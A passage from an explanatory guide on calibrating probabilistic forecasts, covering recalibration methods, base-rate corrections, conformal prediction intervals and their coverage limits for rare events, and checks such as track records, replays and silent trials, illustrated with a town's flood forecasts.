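|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.2% | 5% | 40% | 0.01035 |
| Logistic scaling | 0.35% | 3.7% | 19.5% | 0.00928 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.25% | 5.5% | 40.3% | 0.01038 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.3% | 5% | 16.5% | 0.00925 |

Temperature scaling fails here even with plenty of data. It can only move all forecasts towards 50% or all away from it. The flood system's 0.2% forecasts should move towards 50% and its 40% forecasts away from it, so no temperature can correct both. The method suits classifiers whose probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

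Logistic scaling removes most of the error in the top group, but it lowers the 5% forecasts, which were right, to 3.7%, because its two constants can't fit three groups exactly. Isotonic regression matches the flood rate in all three groups, because the rate already rises from group to group and no groups need to be merged.

With few events, logistic scaling becomes imprecise. On the full record, the 95% interval for the corrected top forecast runs from about 15% to 25%. On a tenth of the record, with 10 floods, it would run from about 8% to 40%, so the correction might be unnecessary. If the record has only two or three floods, and each followed a higher forecast than any dry day did, the best-fitting *a* is infinite and the corrected forecasts go to 0% and 100%.

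Isotonic regression can produce those extremes more easily. If a system issues many different values, the method assigns 0% to every forecast below the lowest one that preceded a flood. It also assigns 100% to the highest forecast on record if a flood followed it. The town avoids this only because its system issues three values. Other users can require a minimum number of events in each group, but this makes the correction coarser.

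A formula with few constants needs less data, but its shape must fit the true relation between forecasts and probabilities. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, compared logistic scaling with binning, which sorts cases into equal-sized groups by forecast and uses each group's observed frequency as the corrected probability. They measured the mean squared distance between the corrected and true probabilities in 100 simulated datasets, and reported the error that a tenth of the datasets exceeded. Binning's error was about seven times that of logistic scaling when the true relation had the logistic shape, but logistic scaling's error was almost five times that of binning when it had another shape. Forecasts in these simulations ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. With rare events, the formula's smaller need for data would probably matter more.

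Binning also improves slowly as data accumulate. The researchers calculate that the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling the number of bins takes about eight times as much data.

### Why the gain needs confirming

The town's 40% forecast becomes 16.5%, plus or minus about 5 points if the cases are independent. The Brier score falls from 0.01035 to 0.00925, which is better than the 0.00990 for a constant forecast of 1%. But the town fitted its three new numbers to the same cases it then scored, so no other three numbers could have scored better on those cases, whatever the true flood rates are.

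Part of the gain is therefore luck. Fitting a group's frequency makes the score look better than it will on new cases by about 2f(1 − f)/N on average, where f is the group's flood rate and N is the total number of cases. Over the three groups, this adds up to 0.00004, so the town should expect a score of about 0.0093 on new data from the same conditions, or about 0.0094 if floods come in clusters of three.

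That loss is small because the town fitted only three numbers. With 100 equal-sized groups, luck would account for about 0.0002, or more than a quarter, of the 0.00065 by which the corrected forecasts beat the constant. If floods came in threes, luck would account for most of that advantage.

The town can check the correction by fitting it to some years of the record and scoring it on the others. This tests the arithmetic, but checking whether the river has changed since then requires new forecasts. If the true rate is 16.5%, about 30 independent cases in the top group would usually be enough to confirm that 40% is too high. The system issues a 40% forecast about seven times a year, so the check would take about four years, or twelve if each storm accounts for three cases.

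### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a bank built its model on data in which 1% of borrowers defaulted, and it now expects 5% to default. It can't fit any of the three methods in the usual way because it has no outcomes yet. It can adjust the model's probabilities with the odds formula, but other formulas also bring the average to 5%, or closer to it, and give individual borrowers very different probabilities.

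Tasche compared eight methods on an invented portfolio with 17 credit scores, in which the mix of scores had also changed. The table shows four methods that illustrate the range. It gives the ROC area that each method's new probabilities would imply if they were right. The ROC area in the original data was 0.80.

| Method | Average forecast | Implied ROC area | Average square root of the forecasts |
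|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every probability, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.132 |
| Odds formula | 6.0% | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| Odds multiplied by whatever constant gives 5% | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.142 |
| Logistic scaling that keeps the ROC area | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.192 |

The odds formula is based on the assumption that the new borrowers' scores are a mixture of the old defaulters' and old non-defaulters' scores, in new proportions. It misses the 5% target because Tasche deliberately chose scores that don't fit this assumption.

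The last method uses the formula for logistic scaling but finds a and b without outcome data. It chooses them so that the average probability is 5% and the implied ROC area is unchanged. Using this method means assuming that the model separates good borrowers from bad ones as well as it did before. The first three methods instead imply that the model has become much better at this, which a bank has little reason to expect in a downturn.

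The choice of method affects how much capital the bank must hold. Required capital rises with the default probability, but more and more slowly, so a portfolio of similar risks needs more capital than one with the same average risk split between very safe and very risky borrowers. The square root in the table, which stands in for the capital formula, is 45% higher with the last method than with the first. Tasche recommends methods that keep the ROC area because they are suitably cautious, but that doesn't show that their probabilities are right. The bank can at least calculate its capital with several methods and see how much the results differ.

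A few new outcomes help a lot if the odds formula's assumption holds. Sun and colleagues simulated a change in base rate from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old cases and 100 new ones. They recalibrated on the old cases, then applied the odds formula using a new base rate estimated from the new cases. The mean squared distance between the corrected and true probabilities was 0.0034, compared with 0.051 when they recalibrated on the new cases alone and 0.019 when they used the old recalibration unchanged. The simulation satisfied the formula's assumption by design. It also had about 10 events among the 100 new cases, whereas 100 days in the town would contain one flood on average.

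### Recalibration when images change

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested whether recalibration still works when images change in realistic ways. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and chest X-rays, examining stained tissue and identifying animals in wildlife photographs. The changed images came from different scanners, hospitals, places or populations, or had a different visual style. They fitted each recalibration method to images like those in the training data, then measured calibration on both familiar and changed images.

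For single models, adding unrelated pictures to the recalibration data helped most. For every task, the researchers added photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This improved calibration on the changed images across all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Temperature scaling with the added pictures was the most consistent method and did at least as well as a newer method designed for changed data. After accounting for the added pictures, the researchers found no significant difference between the recalibration methods.

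The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A likely explanation is that models are too confident about pictures that belong to none of their classes, so including such pictures when fitting the correction lowers confidence on all images. This would improve calibration when a change in the images has made the model overconfident and worsen it otherwise.

That explanation also fits the results for ensembles, which averaged the probabilities of three models. Averaging already tends to lower confidence, and for ensembles, using the unrelated pictures often made calibration worse on both familiar and changed images. Recalibrating each model with ordinary images and then averaging worked better. Ensembles of models adapted from foundation models gave the best calibration overall.

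Some models did well without recalibration. Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, those trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on changed images in seven of the eight tasks. Both methods adjust the training loss to discourage extreme confidence. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

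These results are about confidence in the most likely class, so they don't transfer directly to rare events. A correction that lowers confidence moves a 0.2% flood forecast up towards 50%, whether or not floods have become more common.

### Training that gives extremes more weight

A developer who can retrain the model can make the training loss emphasize extremes more. Wessel and colleagues tested two ways of doing this for British wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second. One adds a penalty for tail miscalibration to the CRPS. The other adds five times the threshold-weighted CRPS, so that errors at thresholds above 12.5 count six times as much as errors below. The table shows how much each error changed compared with training on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

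| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bell-curve formula | Tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Simple bell-curve formula | Weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network that sets the bell curve | Tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network that sets the bell curve | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
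| Neural network that generates samples | Tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Neural network that generates samples | Weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The tail penalty made overall calibration worse for every model, though in the simple model the tail error fell by more in absolute terms than the overall error rose. The weighted CRPS was the better trade-off. It roughly halved the tail error in all three models with almost no loss of performance on common winds, except that the simple model lost some overall calibration.

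The experiments also showed that choosing networks by their average score can miss poor tail calibration. Wessel and colleagues trained each kind of neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Among the networks that set a bell curve, some had reasonable tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. Both changes to the loss reduced this variation. They helped most where the tail had been worst, but the penalty sometimes slightly worsened tails that were already good.

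### Recalibrating by outcome

Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, aim for a similar result without retraining. The usual way to recalibrate a whole predictive distribution is quantile recalibration, which adjusts the distribution until the PIT histogram is flat over all past cases. Faults in a rare region can survive this because they have little effect on the overall histogram. Outcome-conditional recalibration corrects each region separately:

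1. Divide the possible outcomes into intervals, such as prices below zero and several ranges above it.
2. For each interval, take the past cases whose outcome fell inside it. Calculate where each outcome lay within the part of the forecast distribution that covers the interval, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Fit a rising curve that spreads these positions evenly, using isotonic regression. This corrects the shape of the forecast inside the interval.
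4. Multiply each forecast's probability for an interval by a constant for that interval, and rescale so that the probabilities of all the intervals add up to 1. Adjust the constants repeatedly until the average probability of every interval matches how often outcomes fell in it.
5. For a new forecast, apply the curves and constants and join the pieces into one distribution.

The result is calibrated within every interval on the data used for fitting, but not necessarily on new data. Conformal methods, by contrast, build intervals with guaranteed coverage on new data.

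Wessel and Allen tested the method on hourly electricity prices in Germany in 2019 and 2020. These prices fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, and they were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. A neural network forecast each hour's price a day ahead, and the researchers refitted the recalibration every week on the previous 182 days.

| Method | Calibration error for negative prices | Negative prices forecast divided by observed | CRPS (euros per MWh) |
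|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.061 | 0.94 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.064 | 0.97 | 2.67 |
| Recalibration that depends on the forecast | 0.129 | 1.14 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.005 | 1.05 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts gave negative prices about the right total probability but made them too severe. Outcome-conditional recalibration cut the error in severity by more than 90% but raised the CRPS by about 2%. The forecast frequency of negative prices hardly improved, going from 6% too low to 5% too high. Each fit also used few rare events, since 182 days contain about 83 hours with negative prices at the average rate, and these hours often occur consecutively.

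How well the method is calibrated depends on the choice of intervals. On ten standard datasets, it was better calibrated than the alternatives within its own five intervals. But for one of the models, on intervals the method had not been fitted to, cut at the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, its average error was 0.155, compared with 0.119 for the recalibration that depends on the forecast and 0.252 for the original forecasts. A town that cares about a 3.5-metre bank should therefore put a boundary at 3.5 metres.

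### Does this bring back the forecaster's dilemma?

Step 2 selects cases by their outcome, which is how the forecaster's dilemma arises. Allen and colleagues showed that checking severity alone has this weakness, because it misses overstated probabilities. When Wessel and colleagues penalised errors in the severity of strong winds during training but ignored how often such winds occurred, the severity forecasts looked better calibrated and every other measure became much worse. They compared this result to the dilemma.

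Wessel and Allen's definition of calibration guards against the dilemma, though they don't discuss it by name. Besides the right shape within an interval, the definition requires the interval's average forecast probability to equal the observed frequency over all cases, including those in which the event did not happen. Step 4 enforces this second requirement, which a forecaster who exaggerates every risk would fail.

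However, the safeguard works only on average. Suppose the town uses two intervals, below and above the top of the bank. Step 4 then multiplies the odds of every flood forecast by the same number, as a base-rate correction does. The system forecast 138 floods and 100 occurred, so that number is 0.66, and the three forecasts become 0.13%, 3.4% and 31%. They imply the correct total of 100 floods, but the lowest forecasts are further from the observed 0.3%, the middle ones are no longer right, and the top ones are still almost twice the observed rate. The town would do better to correct the flood probabilities with isotonic regression and use the outcome-conditional method only for water depth once the river is over the bank. It should still use a proper score over all cases to choose between rival systems.

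### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Recalibration is the right fix when applying a single function to all the forecasts can correct them. The operator can test this by fitting the function to one period and scoring it on a later one. The recalibrated forecasts should score better than both the original forecasts and a constant base rate. The number of events limits how complex the function can be. With about 10 events, it is safer to adjust only b, and even then the average forecast could be wrong by a factor of two. A few dozen events might be enough to fit both constants of logistic scaling. Isotonic regression needs more events, probably hundreds, if the system issues many different forecast values.

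Retraining is necessary when cases with the same forecast carry different risks. Suppose that after the paving upstream, a forecast of 5% is followed by a flood 15% of the time in heavy rain but only 2% of the time during snowmelt. Recalibration uses only the forecast, so it would give both kinds of day the same probability. The model has to learn the difference from floods after the paving, and the retrained version has to pass all the earlier tests again. Retraining also makes sense when the loss function gave too little weight to extreme events, provided there are enough of them to learn from.

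The operator should withdraw the system if the corrected forecasts can't beat a constant forecast on later data and there are too few new events to retrain it.

The flood system qualifies for recalibration, so the town can lower the 40% forecasts to 16.5% now, since they were clearly too high even after allowing for clusters. It can leave the 5% forecasts unchanged. The evidence for raising the 0.2% forecasts to 0.3% is weak, so that change can wait until there is data from more floods. The town will also need to revise any rule based on the old numbers, such as one that issues warnings at 40%, because the corrected forecasts will never reach that level.

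## Prediction intervals and sets with a coverage guarantee

Recalibration makes probabilities match past frequencies but doesn't guarantee that they will match future ones. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any model's forecasts into prediction intervals, such as a river level between 1.2 and 2.4 metres, or prediction sets, such as a short list of possible diagnoses. It guarantees that, on average, a chosen share of outcomes, such as 90%, will fall inside them. This share is called coverage, and the guarantee holds even if the model is poor, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

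### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the forecast fitted the outcome. For a river level, this can be the size of the error.
3. Choose a miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
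4. For a new case, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the town holds out 19 days, on which the errors in centimetres were 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25, 28, 33, 41, 58 and 95. For 90% coverage, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 58 cm. If the model forecasts a level of 1.80 metres for tomorrow, the interval runs from 1.22 to 2.38 metres.

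The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when sorted with the 19 old ones. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is at most 58 cm. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1/(n + 1) higher. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a worse model gets wider intervals.

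An interval of ±58 cm has the same width in calm and stormy weather. A common alternative starts with the range between the model's own 5th and 95th percentiles and scores each case by how far the outcome fell outside that range, with negative scores for outcomes inside it. A threshold of 20 cm widens every range by 20 cm at each end, and a negative threshold narrows it. Days the model rates as uncertain still get wider intervals. For categories, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true category, so a threshold of 0.9 puts every category with a probability of at least 10% in the set.

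### The number of cases that high coverage needs

With 19 held-out days, a 95% interval uses the largest error, 95 cm. A 99% interval would need the 20th smallest of 19 errors. The method then sets the threshold to infinity, and the interval contains every possible river level, which satisfies the guarantee but helps nobody. A finite interval requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

which is 99 cases for 99% coverage, 999 for 99.9% and 9,999 for 99.99%.

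Even 999 cases are barely enough, because the threshold is then the largest of the 999 errors. The 99.9% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 cases the town might have held out. For the set it actually has, the true miss rate has about a 14% chance of being above 0.2%, twice the intended rate. With 9,999 cases, the miss rate would usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) shows this limit in forecasts of the daily flow of the river Aare at Bern. With up to five years of held-out data, the ordinary method's 99.9% intervals were infinite. Five years contain more than the 999 days normally needed, but the researchers gave more weight to days from the same season, which probably raised that number. At 99.99%, the intervals were infinite even with 15 years.

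They extrapolate by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for tails, to the largest 5% of the scores. To allow for errors in the fit, they set the threshold at the upper end of a confidence interval instead of at the best estimate. With ten years of held-out data, this gave finite intervals that met their coverage targets over the next 38 years, whichever model produced the underlying forecasts. But at 99.99% coverage only 1.4 misses were expected in those 38 years, so even a record with no misses would be compatible with twice the intended miss rate. The extrapolated intervals also lose the guarantee for finite samples, because they depend on the assumed shape of the tail. They left out the years after 1999 because the data had shifted too much.

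### Good average coverage, poor coverage of rare cases

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Conditional coverage is the coverage for cases of a particular kind, and it can be far lower. Suppose a town's 95% intervals cover 96% of outcomes on ordinary days, which make up 98% of the total, and 46% on the stormy remainder:

0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 46% = 95%

The intervals meet their target although they fail more than half the time in storms.

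Prediction sets for a rare event can do even worse. Correcting the town's three flood forecasts to the observed frequencies gives 0.3%, 5% and 16.5%. If the town then uses its 10,000 past cases to build 95% sets from the outcomes "flood" and "no flood", the threshold is 0.05, so a set includes only outcomes with a probability of at least 95%. The set contains only "no flood" after the two lower forecasts and is empty after a forecast of 16.5%. These sets cover 97.3% of all days but none of the 100 floods.

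No method can guarantee the right coverage at every possible input without further assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for continuous inputs, such a method would produce intervals of infinite expected length.

### Coverage by group and by class

A weaker aim is to get the right coverage within a few chosen groups, such as days of heavy rain. The town can run the method separately in each group, but each group then needs enough held-out cases. If heavy rain falls on 2% of days, the 19 cases needed for a 95% interval take about two and a half years to collect, and the 99 needed for a 99% interval take almost 14.

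Class-wise methods instead group cases by their outcome, which is more demanding. Of the 100 floods, 27 followed the lowest forecast, 0.3%, so the town would have to include "flood" in the set every day to cover 95% of floods. With a target of 70%, the sets would include "flood" on 1,000 days and cover 73 floods.

The results can also mislead. If the town chooses a 95% target for dry days too, the set after a forecast of 16.5% contains only "flood", although the system gives an 83.5% chance of no flood. Coverage of floods also does not measure false alarms, so anyone reporting it should report the size of the sets as well.

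*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) measured this trade-off on photographs of 1,081 plant species, some with thousands of training images and others with only a few. All the sets in the table had a target of 90% overall coverage.

| Method | Average number of species in a set | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.57 | 421 |
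| Class-wise | 780 | 0 |
| Adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

A user can't check 780 species by eye. The class-wise sets are this large because many species have too few held-out images to set a finite threshold.

The adjusted method divides the model's probability for each species by that species' share of the training images. A species with a probability of 2% and a 0.01% share gets a ratio of 200, so it ranks above a species with a probability of 50% and a 1% share, which gets a ratio of 50. The guarantee still applies only to the overall average coverage. The counts of poorly covered species are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average of the species' coverage rates, with each species counting equally. Some species can still have poor coverage under that guarantee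 if higher coverage of others offsets it.

### Reweighting old cases after a shift

River levels on successive days are not exchangeable, because a high level today makes a high level tomorrow more likely. This dependence often has little effect on coverage if conditions stay stable. In simulated time series, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that most methods had coverage close to a 90% target when the process did not change. After a shift, the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84%.

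Under covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, Tibshirani and colleagues can restore the guarantee by giving the held-out cases different weights. The weight of a case with inputs x is

w(x) = density of x in the new conditions / density of x in the old conditions

If heavy rain has become 20 times as common, each old day of heavy rain gets a weight of 20. The method adds up the weights from the lowest score upward, and the threshold is the score at which the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is still unknown and so is treated as infinite. If the new case carries more than a share α of the total weight, the interval is infinite.

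The table shows how quickly this happens, assuming 1,000 held-out days and new conditions in which 20% of days have heavy rain. The last column is for a new day of heavy rain.

| Heavy-rain days among the 1,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Highest coverage with a finite interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 900 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 215 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 83.3% |

In the last row, a single old storm represents a fifth of the new conditions, and the town can't get even a 90% interval for the next storm. If the old record contains no such storms, the ratio is undefined and the method doesn't apply.

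Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with an artificial shift in two of the five inputs and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

Forecasters seldom know the true weights, so the researchers also estimated them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and using its odds as the weights. This gave 91.0% coverage. One classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new, which made the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. With dozens of input variables and a larger shift, the estimates would probably be much worse. The weights also can't correct for a change in how the river responds to rain.

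### Adjusting the interval after each error

Adaptive conformal inference does not need to know what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate used to build the next interval after every outcome:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − error)

The error is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With a 90% target, a miss lowers α by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval. A hit raises α by 0.1γ, so nine hits offset one miss.

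Suppose the river falls outside the prediction interval on each day of a three-day flood, and every interval for the next 27 days contains the outcome. The table compares a step size of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, with one of 0.05. The percentages are the levels (1 − α) of the intervals used each day.

| Day | Outcome | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
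| 1 | Flood, missed | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Flood, missed | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | Flood, missed | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 4 | Normal, covered | 91.4% | Infinite interval |
| 13 | Normal, covered | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 31 | Normal | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With the small step, the interval has barely widened by the time the flood ends. With the large step, it becomes infinite the day after the flood and stays infinite for about a week. In both cases, the intervals missed 3 outcomes in 30 days, all during the flood, which gives 90% coverage.

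Long-run coverage approaches the target whatever the data do. If α falls below zero, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so α rises again. If α goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α falls. Since α can't drift away, hits and misses have to balance in the intended proportion. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T forecasts the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

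where α₁ is the starting value. With a start at 0.1 and a step of 0.005, this is 181/T, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,100 forecasts, or 50 years of daily ones. The rate usually settles much sooner, but the guarantee itself is weak over any period that matters to a forecaster on duty.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, intervals with a fixed α failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage. However, Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so ten misses in a row would lower a window's coverage by only two percentage points.

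A system can reach its target coverage over a long period with useless intervals. If it issued an infinite interval on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth, it would have exactly 90% coverage. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same criticism of the long-run guarantee.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that enforcing the long-run rate too tightly can make individual intervals worse. Perfect 90% intervals would miss about 1,000 of 10,000 independent outcomes, give or take 30 by chance. An algorithm that must stay closer to 1,000 than that has to make some intervals too narrow after too few misses and too wide after too many. Limiting how far the miss rate can deviate from its target does not make errors grow at a faster rate over time if the limit shrinks no faster than 1/√T,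 where T is the number of forecasts. Tighter limits do, even when conditions are stable.

### Weather extremes

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) applied an adaptive method to three weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The method adjusted the intervals separately for each place, variable and lead time, and was tested on data from 2022 to 2024. Average coverage almost exactly matched the 90% target, typically coming within one percentage point of it within days. The CRPS barely changed, so the intervals did not reach this coverage by being needlessly wide.

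The researchers also looked at days when temperature or rain exceeded its local 95th percentile. The original forecasts had lower coverage on these days than overall. The adjustment raised coverage on average, but it remained below the target, especially for heavy rain. The coverage guarantee does not apply to such a subset of days.

Part of that shortfall comes from choosing days by their outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always issued the range from the long-run 5th to 95th percentile would cover 90% of all days but none of these extreme days, so low coverage on them does not prove that the interval is faulty.

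### What an expert can infer from a 95% set

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A set also doesn't rank its contents, so a doctor who receives three possible diagnoses can't tell from the set whether one is far more likely than the others. Experiments are needed to learn how people decide in that position.

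For a single case, an expert can infer only that the prediction set came from a method that captures the outcome in about 95% of cases overall, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The chance that this particular set contains the outcome may be higher or much lower.

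## Checks experts can make before relying on a system

Duty forecasters and doctors usually receive a system together with test results that its developers chose. They can do much of the checking themselves, even without access to the model. Some checks need only old records, while others take months of new forecasts.

### A track record for similar cases

A forecaster facing a thunderstorm needs to know how the system has performed in thunderstorms, and an average over all weather can hide this. For *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) held 16 meetings with Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences about an AI model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead. Korean forecasters wanted to know whether the model had consistent biases in particular types of rainfall, why it predicted that rain would develop or die out,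 and how reliable its predictions were locally.

To meet the first request, the researchers sorted cases from 2020 into five types.

| Type of rainfall | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monsoon front, central region | 280 |
| Isolated thunderstorm | 53 |
| Extratropical cyclone, east coast | 43 |
| Monsoon front, southern region | 29 |
| Extratropical cyclone, inland | 24 |

The model's one-hour forecasts did best on inland cyclones, the type with the fewest cases. That ranking is weak evidence, especially if several of the 24 cases came from the same storm. A track record should therefore give the number of events next to every result.

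Local reliability was harder to provide. Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 0.320 to 0.003 for forecasts six hours ahead, but only from 0.232 to 0.168 at four hours. Each figure is an average for one lead time, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether the probabilities are right in a particular valley.

The town's forecasters could break down their own system's record in the same way. Suppose they split the 200 forecasts of 40% by the weather that prompted them.

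| Weather | Forecasts of 40% | Floods | Observed frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter rain | 130 | 24 | 18% | 12–26% |
| Spring snowmelt | 50 | 8 | 16% | 7–29% |
| Summer storms | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1–25% |

All three intervals exclude 40%, so the forecasters can reject that number for each kind of weather. The corrected forecast of 16.5% fits all three, but the summer record would also fit a true rate of 1% or 20%. Cases in smaller groups are more relevant but provide weaker evidence. With 20 groups, about one would fail a 5% test by chance. The forecasters must also group cases by something they knew at the time, such as the season, because sorting by outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

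A system's track record also depends on which data its forecasts are checked against. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over Africa. The continent has few rain gauges, so they checked the forecasts against three rainfall datasets. Over all areas, the AI models did better than ECMWF against the first dataset and about the same against the second. Against the third, every model except GraphCast did worse than a forecast based on long-run averages.

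The results agreed better once the researchers separated wet areas from dry ones. In wet areas, the AI models scored better than ECMWF against all three datasets, although the advantage mostly disappeared above 2,000 metres. Forecasters in the highlands would therefore have less reason than those in wet lowlands to switch to an AI model. Nath and colleagues recalibrated every model to the local data before scoring it, so the results show how well the forecasts could do after correction, but not whether the raw probabilities are right.

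### Replays of past extremes

Experts often ask how a system would have handled a disaster they remember. Testing it on that event can reveal faults that average scores hide. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) examines forecasts of an index that measures how favourable conditions were for tornadoes on 19 May 2025. All four AI models produced much smoother maps than the ERA5 reconstruction. Even in forecasts made a day ahead, they missed a small area of low values near the Red River, in the southern United States, where a pool of cold air had probably formed. A forecaster who saw those maps would know not to rely on their fine detail, but couldn't tell from one day how often such errors occur.

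Forecasts of a single storm can support opposite conclusions about a model, depending on which ones an expert checks. In *AICON*, Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) describe an AI model of the same name that Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), now uses alongside its physics-based model, ICON. They compared four forecasts of Typhoon Sinlaku, which reached Category 5 in April 2026. AICON predicted the track better than ICON in the forecasts started on 9 and 10 April. It lost that advantage in the forecasts started over the next two days, as the storm rapidly intensified, and its track from 12 April ran partly outside the range of the whole ICON ensemble.

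Experts should therefore choose the cases by a written rule before they see any results. The town could draw ten floods at random from its record and add ten days when heavy rain fell but the river stayed within its banks, so that the check can also reveal false alarms. The system must not have trained on any of these cases. *FAST-ML* (2026), a study of tropical cyclone intensity, kept all storms from 2025 out of training and tuning, then used selected high-impact storms as case studies. This prevents the model from memorising the storms, but the selection leaves out storms that looked dangerous and then weakened.

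Developers should also use a rule to choose which forecast to show. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) replays two storms that produced three tornadoes near the border of Nebraska and Iowa on 17 April 2025. It shows the first ensemble member from StormScope, the AI model it introduces, and from each of the two rival models. This keeps the developers from picking whichever member looks best, but a single member doesn't show what probability the ensemble gave to the storms.

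Forecasters should also work out in advance what a replay would show if the probabilities were calibrated. If ten of the town's floods were drawn at random, the system would have placed about three of them, on average, in its lowest group, and none would have a forecast above 16.5% after recalibration. Each of the ten could therefore look like a failure.

People who build forecasting bots, which use language models to predict world events, also struggle to find good test cases. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in forecasting tournaments. One tested on 17 questions and called the results "incredibly noisy". With 17 yes-or-no questions, a bot that is right 70% of the time would match or beat one that is right 80% of the time in about a third of tests, if their errors are independent. Another builder used up to 100 past questions,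 at about a dollar each, and still found the results noisy. Some chose questions because they knew the answers or had seen other bots get them wrong. Such questions can expose bugs, but they don't represent those the bot will face.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the operator logs and scores forecasts for real cases, but nobody acts on them, so the forecasts can't change the outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the leader of a project writing guidance for silent trials wants these trials to become mandatory for medical AI.

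In *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025) ran a silent trial at Stanford of a model that predicts whether a genetic test will find a harmful mutation linked to blood cancer. They trained it on 3,472 past test orders, then connected it to live patient records from June 2022 to March 2023. For each new order, the model made a prediction that the doctors didn't see.

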